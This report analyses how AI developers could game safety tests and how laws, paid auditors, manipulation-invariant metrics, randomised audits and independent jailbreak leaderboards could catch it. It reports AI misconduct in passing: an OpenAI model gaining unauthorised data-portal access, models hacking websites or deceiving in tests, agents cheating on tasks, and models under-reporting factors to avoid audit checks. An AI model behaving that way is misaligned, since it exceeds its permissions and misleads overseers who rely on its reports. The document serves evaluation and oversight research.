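Volkswagen and Meta could each influence a test of their own product, and each stood to gain from a good result. An AI developer often has more control than either, because it can run its own safety test from start to finish and decide what to publish. Other arrangements divide these roles:

| Who runs the test | Who chooses the grader | Who pays | Who publishes | What the tester gains from a good score |
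|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Sales and an earlier release |
| A hired evaluator | Usually the evaluator | The developer | Often the developer | A client that may come back |
| A deployer | The deployer | The deployer | Usually nobody | An earlier launch |
| A public institute | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute, the developer or neither | Little, though it may need the developer's cooperation |

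A deployer wants to launch its product, but it also has to answer to its customers if the model harms them, so it has more reason than a hired evaluator to want an accurate score.

### When gaming pays

A developer that cared only about money would game a test when:

gain > (chance of detection × penalty) + cost of gaming

The gain is the extra profit from publishing the gamed score instead of the honest one. The penalty is everything the developer would lose if someone caught it. Here are some invented numbers, in millions of dollars:

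| Case | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Cost of gaming | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5% | 100 | 1 | +14 |
| Smaller gain | 5 | 5% | 100 | 1 | −1 |
| Likelier detection | 20 | 25% | 100 | 1 | −6 |
| Larger penalty | 20 | 5% | 500 | 1 | −6 |
| Costlier gaming | 20 | 5% | 100 | 16 | −1 |

At the starting point, the developer expects to lose $5 million through detection and spends $1 million on gaming, for an expected net gain of $14 million. Any one of the other four changes makes gaming unprofitable. With the original gain, penalty and cost, the developer breaks even when the chance of detection is 19%.

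Regrading stored replies with a more lenient prompt is cheap, hard to detect and easy to defend as an honest choice, which also lowers the likely penalty. Adding a protective prompt only to benchmark requests is riskier, because a customer could repeat the test with new prompts, and the company would struggle to explain why its code detects HarmBench. A developer weighing only cost and risk would therefore look for a lenient grader long before writing software that detects tests, as Volkswagen's did.

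Employees have different financial incentives from their employer. A manager might earn a bonus for releasing a model on time, while the company would pay any fine, perhaps after the manager had left. Gaming a safety grader can therefore benefit a team even when it doesn't benefit the company.

### Reasons to test honestly

A developer caught gaming a grader can lose customers as well as pay fines. If the developer at the starting point would also lose $300 million in business, its expected loss would rise from $5 million to $20 million. With the $1 million cost of gaming added, it would be slightly worse off than if it had been honest. Exposure can also damage trust inside the company, as LeCun said it did at Meta after Llama 4.

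A developer also needs to know how harmful its model is. A gamed score can hide a fault that later injures someone and leads to a lawsuit. Safety researchers who see managers ignoring their results may resign or talk to the press.

But a developer could run a careful test in private to get the accurate results it needs, and advertise the results of a more flattering test. The private results would then be strong evidence against it if an investigator had the power to demand them.

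### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its main testing duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a grader or a maximum harmful-response rate. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so the Act doesn't require developers to hire outside testers.

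The European Commission released a Code of Practice in July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. Providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise rigorous evaluations with internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Their methods for drawing out a model's abilities must match those of likely misusers and the model's expected use, including its scaffolding and tools, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns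 on AI risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes the chapter as relevant only to providers of models, not AI systems, so a company that builds a chat app on somebody else's model has no duties under it.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer could exploit the first exception by using a gamed score to claim that its new model is as safe as a comparable one, and so avoid the outside test that might have exposed the gaming.

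The Code also asks signatories to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. In the invented system from the start of this report, 20% of replies are harmful and the grader misses 60% of those, so 12% of all replies are harmful but labelled safe. Five random replies would include at least one of these only about 47% of the time, while fifty would do so more than 99% of the time.

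Regulators can also test a model themselves. Article 92 allows this when the provider has not supplied enough information to judge whether it complies, or when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The European Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's activity, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the test prompts and prepare for them.

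The Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Using the earlier gain of $20 million and cost of $1 million, gaming would lose money on average at that penalty once the chance of detection passed about 3%. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they probably would not do so over a single disputed grader.

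### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators or name their graders.

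SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If these penalties were the developer's only loss, gaming would still be profitable in the earlier example's starting case even if detection were certain, because the developer would gain $20 million and lose $2 million.

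The law may do more to raise the chance of detection. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee might know, for example, that managers rejected five graders before choosing a sixth, which outsiders could not work out from the published score.

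New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has had to comply. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

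### Australia's proposed law

On 10 November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

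The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. One of them is to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

None of this is law yet, and the government has set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A duty to "allow" evaluation could mean that the regulator chooses the evaluators and gives them access to the released product, which would make it hard for a developer to control the result. It could also let the developer choose the evaluators and decide what they see, which would add little to what some companies already do voluntarily.

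### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no comparable federal law on safety testing, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen for advertising its cars as "clean diesel".

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's Axios report *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On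 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC has not found that either company gamed a safety test or broke the law. Public concern has centred on incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, which differs from a developer misreporting a score. But an investigator who suspected gaming would want much the same documents, because marketing materials and internal records can be used to compare what a company told the public with what it knew.

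The inquiry also involves METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, list it as a subject of the investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, mentions only a plan to request information from it. An outside evaluator may be included only because it holds useful records, so METR's inclusion is not evidence of a dishonest test.

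In a separate case, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is. The allegation is unproven, but it is more closely related to safety scores because it concerns what a company told its users.

### Which kinds of gaming the rules would catch

The specialised laws do not cover many of the tests in earlier sections. California's SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that hid how often its chatbot encourages self-harm would not break SB 53, because each reply endangers one person. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes effects on public health and fundamental rights. The FTC's authority has no casualty or damage threshold, but it applies only when someone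 has made a misleading claim to consumers or treated them unfairly.

Where the rules do apply, they would probably work like this:

| Rule | Grader chosen for its low score | Undisclosed system prompt in the test | Misleading average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Perhaps, if officials read the replies | Probably | Probably |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only with inside information | Only with inside information or a repeat test | Unlikely |
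| Australia's proposal | Depends on who chooses the evaluator | Depends on the access required | Depends on what evaluators may publish |
| FTC law on deception | Perhaps, using subpoenaed records | Probably, if customers relied on the score | Perhaps |

A lenient grader is the hardest case. The Code's requirement of internal validity ought to rule one out, but "the state of the art" includes graders that miss a large share of harmful replies, and a developer could cite published papers that used the same grader. SB 53's good-faith exemption would also protect the developer, unless a document showed that it chose the grader to get a better score. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Such a rule would help an investigator more than a ban on false statements, because it would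 leave a record of the tests to check.

Changing the system prompt between testing and deployment is easier to address. Under the Code, tests should match the expected use, and outside evaluators get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A Commission expert with access to the hosting infrastructure could compare the live prompt with the one used in the test. Under US law, a company that advertised one configuration's score to customers who received another would be making the kind of claim the FTC pursues, and the agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later breaks it.

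An average can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Signatories of the Code have to analyse each systemic risk separately, so a low average over ten kinds of harm would not excuse a high rate for one of them. SB 53 requires only summaries, so developers can report averages. The FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives, so an accurate figure can still be deceptive if it leads reasonable customers to a false belief that affects their choice. For example, it might be deceptive for a company to quote its average over all users to the makers of an app for teenagers.

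### Testing by developers and by outsiders

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They have the weights, the unreleased versions and the records of real use, and they can test a model every few days during training, when problems are easiest to fix. Outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Developers' staff also know which weaknesses earlier versions had. Secrecy also matters, because some test prompts concern weapons and each additional person with access to the weights could steal or leak them.

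Outside evaluators find problems that developers miss. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes independent evaluations as a complement to internal ones, and cites a developer that strengthened its safeguards after learning which attacks had worked. Outside evaluators can also keep their prompts and grader secret from the developer.

The value of an outside test depends on what the tester can see. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) says most external evaluation amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe", and compares it to doing biology without a microscope. That is unfair to tests that ask for help with a crime and read the answer. But an outsider who sees only replies can't tell whether the developer has added a protective prompt just for the test, and deeper access would help detect one.

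A developer's frequent private tests are the best way to find and fix faults, but a score meant to persuade customers or regulators needs to be based at least partly on replies that an outsider has collected from the released product and graded independently.

### Who pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the next contract and an unhappy developer can hire someone else. It can be lenient without falsifying anything, by agreeing to the client's preferred system prompt or choosing the more lenient of two reasonable graders. This arrangement is common elsewhere. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits of themselves.

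The best evidence of the harm that can result when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment on pollution audits there. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. They later added bonuses for accuracy. The auditors became much less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

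The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. Rechecking may have mattered just as much, and it is harder in AI safety, where two careful people can disagree about a reply. Still, regulators could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a shared fund, a regulator would assign the evaluators, and a second team would regrade a sample of the replies.

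Under EU rules, the European Commission appoints the experts for its own evaluations of AI models. Before doing so, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave few candidates, because many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

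An unpaid evaluator still has a conflict of interest, because it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and may soften a report to make sure it receives the next one. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, takes that bargaining power away from the developer.

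## An audit score that rephrasing cannot lower

An auditor with independent funding and a legal right of access can still get a misleading result if the company can lower its score by presenting the same harmful material differently. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a score that doesn't fall when a company does this. Burnat and Davidson designed it for audits of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a social media feed.

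The UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act make platforms responsible for what their feeds show children. Feeds are children's main pathway to harm online, according to the UK regulator, Ofcom (2026). It found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had come across harmful content within four weeks, and 35% of those remembered seeing some while scrolling a feed. Ofcom is considering whether to use its powers to require independent audits and to watch platforms' algorithms at work.

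Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommended that certain services act to remove illegal content from children's feeds. The government laid the change before Parliament the same day, according to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). None of the main measures that Ofcom lists sets a pass mark for a harm score. Burnat and Davidson argue that regulators increasingly treat such scores as evidence of compliance, but the pass-or-fail audit they analyse is still largely hypothetical. When Ofcom's earlier consultation warned about gaming of recommender systems, it meant users who manipulate rankings, not platforms that manipulate audits.

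### Variants, classes and exposure

A variant is one way of presenting an item, such as a video with a particular thumbnail and caption. Variants that mean the same thing for the audit's purposes form a semantic class. Burnat and Davidson build an example from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. Four of its sentences express hatred of women, with the verbs "hate", "despise", "detest" and "loathe". They share a target and make the same kind of statement, so an auditor could put them in one class.

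The auditor publishes the classes before the audit, along with the rules for forming them. The rules specify which kinds of change count, which features a change must preserve, and how confident the auditor must be that two variants are equivalent. The auditor links every pair of variants that meets the rules, and each connected group becomes a class.

A platform's strategy is the share of recommendations it gives to each variant. Let x(v) be the share for variant v, let h(v) be 1 if v is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let m(v) be the grader's score for v, from 0 to 1. Then:

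harmful exposure = sum of x(v) × h(v) over all variants

audit metric = sum of x(v) × m(v) over all variants

The platform passes if its audit metric is no higher than a fixed limit, the audit budget. Suppose a platform gives 30% of its recommendations to a harmful video scored 0.9 and 70% to a harmless one scored 0.1. The platform's harmful exposure is 0.30 and its audit metric is 0.34.

### Why scoring each variant fails

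Now suppose the harmful video has a second caption that means the same thing but scores only 0.2. If the platform switches to that caption, its audit metric drops to 0.13 while its harmful exposure stays at 0.30.

Burnat and Davidson call a metric manipulation invariant if it depends only on how much exposure each class gets, not on which variants the platform picks within a class. A metric that scores variants directly lacks this property if two variants in the same class have different scores, because the platform can move its recommendations from one to the other. Pinneri and Louizos found that real graders often score paraphrases differently.

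### The semantic envelope

The proposed repair is to give every variant the highest score in its class:

envelope score of v = highest m(u) among all variants u in the same class as v

Both captions in the example then score 0.9, and switching between them changes nothing. Burnat and Davidson call this the semantic envelope.

They also prove that the envelope score is the least conservative repair that gives all the variants in a class the same score and never lowers a variant's original score. Any such repair must set the shared score at least as high as the highest original score in the class, which is the envelope score.

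The second property is a choice, since giving each variant its class's average score would also stop the platform from gaining by switching captions. But averaging would score the obvious version of a harmful item lower than the grader did.

The envelope also puts a ceiling on harmful exposure. Let α be the lowest envelope score of any harmful class. Each recommendation of a harmful item then contributes at least α to the total score, and harmless items can't contribute less than zero, so:

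harmful exposure ≤ audit metric / α

This holds for every strategy the platform might choose. The paper's main example has four harmless items and three harmful ones, each in two versions. The table leaves out three of the harmless items, which score between 0.05 and 0.10. The last column shows how much the platform gains from showing an item, for example in viewing time.

| Item | Direct score | Envelope score | Value to platform |
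|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable harmless item | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful item 1, original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful item 1, altered | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful item 2, original | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Harmful item 2, altered | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Harmful item 3, original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Harmful item 3, altered | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Here α is 0.85, so a platform that passes an audit with a budget of 0.20 has a harmful exposure of at most 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. With direct scores, the divisor is the lowest score of any harmful variant, 0.10, and the upper bound is 0.20/0.10, or 2.0. That bound is useless because exposure can never exceed 1. With class averages, the lowest score is 0.475 and the bound is 0.421.

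With direct scores, the most profitable strategy is to show everyone the altered version of harmful item 1. It scores 0.15, so the platform passes even though every recommendation is harmful. With envelope scores, the most profitable strategy is to mix that item with the best harmless one, and the platform reaches the budget when 7.4% of its recommendations are harmful. This is well below the ceiling of 23.5% because the harmless item uses up much of the budget. With class averages, the harmful share would be 14.6%.

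### Tests on invented catalogues

Burnat and Davidson repeated the comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogues, each with five harmless and five harmful classes. At a budget of 0.20, the most profitable strategy under direct scoring made essentially all recommendations harmful. The harmful share averaged 11.6% under the envelope and 26.6% under class averages. In every catalogue, it was at least 76 percentage points lower under the envelope than under direct scoring.

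The design of the catalogues made this result nearly inevitable. Every harmful class contained an altered version that scored low and was slightly more valuable to the platform than the original, so a platform seeking profit would choose it. The experiment shows what happens when such versions exist, but not how often they exist on real platforms. It also suggests why platforms would dislike the repair, which lowered the platform's average value per recommendation from 0.887 to 0.684.

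The researchers also checked the mathematics by computer. They tried 53,130 strategies on a smaller catalogue, and none exceeded the envelope's ceiling. Two separate programs for solving logical constraints then searched five catalogues for counterexamples and found none. The proofs are short enough to check by hand, so these searches mainly guard against mistakes in the code.

Another example used real sentences from HateCheck with invented scores. The most profitable strategy gave 47.2% harmful exposure under direct scoring and 17.2% under the envelope. No one has tested the method on a working platform, and Burnat and Davidson say their results don't show it is ready for one.

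### Disputed classes and wrong labels

The ceiling's reliability depends on how well the variants are grouped into classes. Small differences can add up along a chain of links, so that the first and last variants in a class no longer mean the same thing. If one is harmful and the other isn't, no single label is correct for the whole class.

Narrow classes cause the opposite problem. In one test, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 split a harmful item's two versions into separate classes. The altered version then kept its own low score, α fell from 0.85 to 0.10, and the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 became useless again.

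Burnat and Davidson find that a platform gains nothing by lobbying the regulator for wider classes if the added variants really are equivalent. A platform would do better to lobby for narrower classes. It could argue, for instance, that a video with a warning in its caption is a different item from the same video without one, and some of those arguments would be reasonable.

To allow for mistakes in the labels, the researchers add a term to the ceiling:

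harmful exposure ≤ audit metric / α + η

Here η is the largest share of exposure that could fall on wrongly labelled variants. If α is 0.90, the budget is 0.20 and η is 0.18, the ceiling is 0.402, compared with 0.222 if every label is right.

To set η, an auditor has to limit the chance of error for each variant separately, rather than use the average agreement between annotators. If people agree on 99 of 100 variants, a platform could still give all its recommendations to the hundredth. Checking each variant takes more work than the paper implies. Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three annotations per variant, and estimate that a class of 20 variants would take about an hour. But even when three annotators all agree, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is 63%. Lowering it to 18% takes about 16 unanimous annotations per variant, or more than five hours for the class. The auditor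 could instead assume that every class that passes a basic check is correctly labelled and set η to zero, but the ceiling would then depend on that assumption.

The method also can't help with harm that the grader misses in every version. If the highest score in some harmful class is 0.05, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately as uncertified until someone improves the grader. The method doesn't cover kinds of variant that the published rules leave out either, and a platform could read the rules and invent new ones.

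### Grading a model's reply in several forms

Burnat and Davidson don't apply the envelope to language models' replies, but a tester could adapt it by rewriting each reply in several equivalent forms, grading them all, and keeping the worst score. One form might be a plain list of the reply's main points, and another might leave out the opening and closing sentences.

Grading reworded versions of each reply along with the original would remove much of the benefit of adding a token refusal or retelling instructions as a story. A developer could still train its model to open with an apology, but the grader would also see the reply without it. Testers could do this with graders they already have.

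The guarantee is weaker for a chatbot than for a recommender. A recommender's catalogue is fixed when the audit begins, so the auditor can list its classes in advance. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so the tester has to build a class around each one, and the forms made from a story may differ from those made from a plain answer with the same content. Forms that strip out the style, such as a bare list of the instructions given, should make the two sets more similar.

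The rewriting can also go wrong. A model asked to restate harmful instructions may refuse or leave out the dangerous part. This does limited damage because the original reply still counts. A rewrite that adds harmful detail is worse, since one such rewrite is enough to make a safe reply count as harmful.

Even with perfect rewriting, every extra form gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. If the grader's mistakes on different forms are independent, then with n forms:

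share of safe replies flagged = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

If a grader has a false positive rate (FPR) of 2% and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of nine forms of a harmless reply is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. With three forms it is about 6%. Real mistakes are not independent, because all the forms have the same content. If the grader made exactly the same mistakes on every form, the figure would stay at 2%. Encouragingly, Pinneri and Louizos found that their graders very rarely flagged a paraphrase of a clearly safe reply, though wrongful flags would probably be more common for borderline replies.

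Suppose a system gives 1,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, in a style that makes the grader miss 60% of the harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 2%, grading each reply once gives a measured harm rate of 9.6%. If grading nine forms of each reply cuts the misses to 5% but raises the false positive rate to 17%, the measured harm rate is about 33%, much higher than the true 20%.

That figure would describe the system unfairly, but it would still be more useful for comparisons. If the nine forms remove the effect of style, a rival that is equally harmful in plain prose would also score about 32%, and neither developer could gain by changing its model's tone. The tester could also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, which turns the 32% back into 20%. The correction is more dependable here because a change of style is less likely to alter the error rates.

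A tester could reduce the false alarms by counting a reply as harmful only if the grader flags at least two of its nine forms. If the grader's mistakes were independent, only 1.3% of safe replies would then fail. The result would still not depend on which form the model used, as long as the nine forms were the same. But a harmful reply that the grader recognises in only one form would pass, and the envelope is meant to catch exactly those replies.

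The ceiling on harm is harder to carry over. When a grader answers only "harmful" or "safe", a harmful reply has an envelope score of 1 if the grader catches any form and 0 if it catches none. A single harmful reply that passes in every form would therefore lower α to 0 and leave no ceiling. This is likely to happen in any large test. The acrostics in *Who Judges the Judges?*, for example, got past all seven graders most of the time, although a form that spelled out the hidden phrase might have helped the graders catch them. The tester would need to have people read some of the replies that passed, then add the estimated share of missed harm to the measured rate.

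### Audits that depend on what the company reports

The envelope deals with how an auditor scores material, but an auditor with limited time must also choose what to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (October 2026) that a seemingly sensible way of choosing can reward under-reporting.

They studied models' explanations of their own answers. A model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the question, or factor, influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. To check a factor, the auditor changes it several times and counts how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its rating and that result. Let p be the model's rating, d the true chance that changing the factor changes the answer, and n the number of changes tried. Then:

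expected loss from a factor = chance of a check × [(p − d)² + d(1 − d)/n]

The last term comes from random variation in the auditor's test, so even an honest model loses some points.

If an auditor saves money by checking only the factors that the model rates as important, the model can avoid a check by giving a factor a low rating. For example, if a factor changes the answer half the time and each check uses three tries, the model loses 0.083 points on average per check for an honest rating of 0.5, but loses nothing for a rating of 0 because the auditor never checks that factor.

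In report-independent auditing, the chance of a check is the same whatever the model reports. The penalty per check is then 0.333 points for a rating of 0 and still 0.083 for the honest rating. Because the model can no longer affect how often the auditor checks, its best choice is the honest rating, which minimizes the squared difference. Every factor needs some chance of a check, even if it is small.

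Zhang and colleagues also tried giving a bonus for each checked factor that the model had reported. This stopped the under-reporting but rewarded the model for exaggerating factors that had no influence. A better compromise is to spread 10% of the checks evenly across all factors and use the reports to allocate the other 90%, without increasing the total number of checks. The proof for this mixed rule shows only that honest reporting scores better than rating every factor 0, once the evenly spread share is large enough. The researchers tested subtler distortions by simulation.

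The simulated agent always chose the report that would lose the fewest points. The data came from 4,000 answers by five models to questions about social bias, arithmetic, reading and general knowledge. When the chance of a check rose with the rating, the agent rated 36.9% of the factors at 0 to avoid losing points. When the chance of a check did not depend on the report, all its ratings were truthful, and with the 10% compromise about 98% were.

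The five real models, three from Qwen and two from DeepSeek, behaved less strategically. Each chose from a list of reports that included the honest one and one that rated everything at 0. When the list showed each report's expected reward, the models overwhelmingly under-reported with the first rule and reported honestly with the second. This mostly shows that they can pick the largest number from a list. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they under-reported more under the first rule, most clearly in the two strongest models. The researchers describe this as evidence of a direction, not of a settled strategy.

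None of these experiments involved a safety audit, and a company's managers would probably understand the incentive without a table of rewards. Suppose a developer rates its model's risk in ten categories, from fraud to self-harm, and an auditor gives the higher-rated categories more of its 1,000 test prompts. The developer could rate its weakest category close to zero so that few prompts test it. Having people review only flagged replies leaves a similar gap, because no one checks the rest.

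If the auditor instead reserved 10% of the prompts and spread them evenly, each category would have at least ten reserved prompts. If the model gave harmful replies to 20% of the prompts in the hidden category, ten prompts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. At a rate of 5%, the chance would be only 40%, so an auditor worried about rarer harms would have to reserve more prompts.

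## Independent tests with private prompts and human checks

A model can get a flattering result if its developer knows the test prompts in advance, even when the auditor spreads them evenly over every category, so it matters who writes the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) admits that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Two outside organisations, Gray Swan (an AI security company) and FAR.AI (a research nonprofit), now write their own tests and publish the results for named models.

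### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 78 models by early December 2026. The company's researchers write its 17 benchmarks, run them on new releases and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. The table shows three results from November 2026, in per cent. The weapons columns show the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last column shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

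| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Attackers rarely stop after one attempt, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4% per attempt is less reassuring than it looks. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 51% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Astra at least once, and a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chances may differ.

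The attacks come from public contests in which people try to break models without knowing whose they are. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Spending one minute reading each break would take about 2,600 hours, so software presumably does most of the grading.

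Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports prize money of $300,000. The prize money gives contestants a reason to look for replies that a grader wrongly counts as breaks, which would make models look worse than they are. It also gives them a reason to complain when a grader rejects a real break, which no one has in a developer's private test.

Gray Swan doesn't state on the tracker's front page which settings or grader produced its rates, whether people check the verdicts, or who pays for the work, though it links to a methodology page and an independence policy. The company also does business with developers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and the Future of Life Institute lists it among one developer's pre-release testers. The 100 or so signatories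 of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators who work inside AI companies to have no other significant business with those companies.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. The team had a language model with its safeguards disabled draft 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever the reason for asking, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. The team based some of these on an earlier research dataset, and no experts reviewed them.

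The team also collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, mostly from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the team dropped any attack that did badly on a small sample of requests.

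Every attack went through the company's ordinary API, so the results reflect any filters the company runs for API customers. The team set most models to reason at length, which generally makes them harder to break. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that earlier evaluations often treated models like chatbots. FAR.AI's test also treats them this way and used no scaffold, so it provides little evidence about agents.

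| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The ranking also doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would come first. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a test of national security and public safety risks, assesses both harmful and useful replies.

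FAR.AI left the details of successful attacks out of its public report and held some attacks back altogether. But it sent the companies an unredacted version before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. Blocking those attacks protects the public, but it would also improve a company's score if FAR.AI repeated them, even if the model were no better at resisting other attacks.

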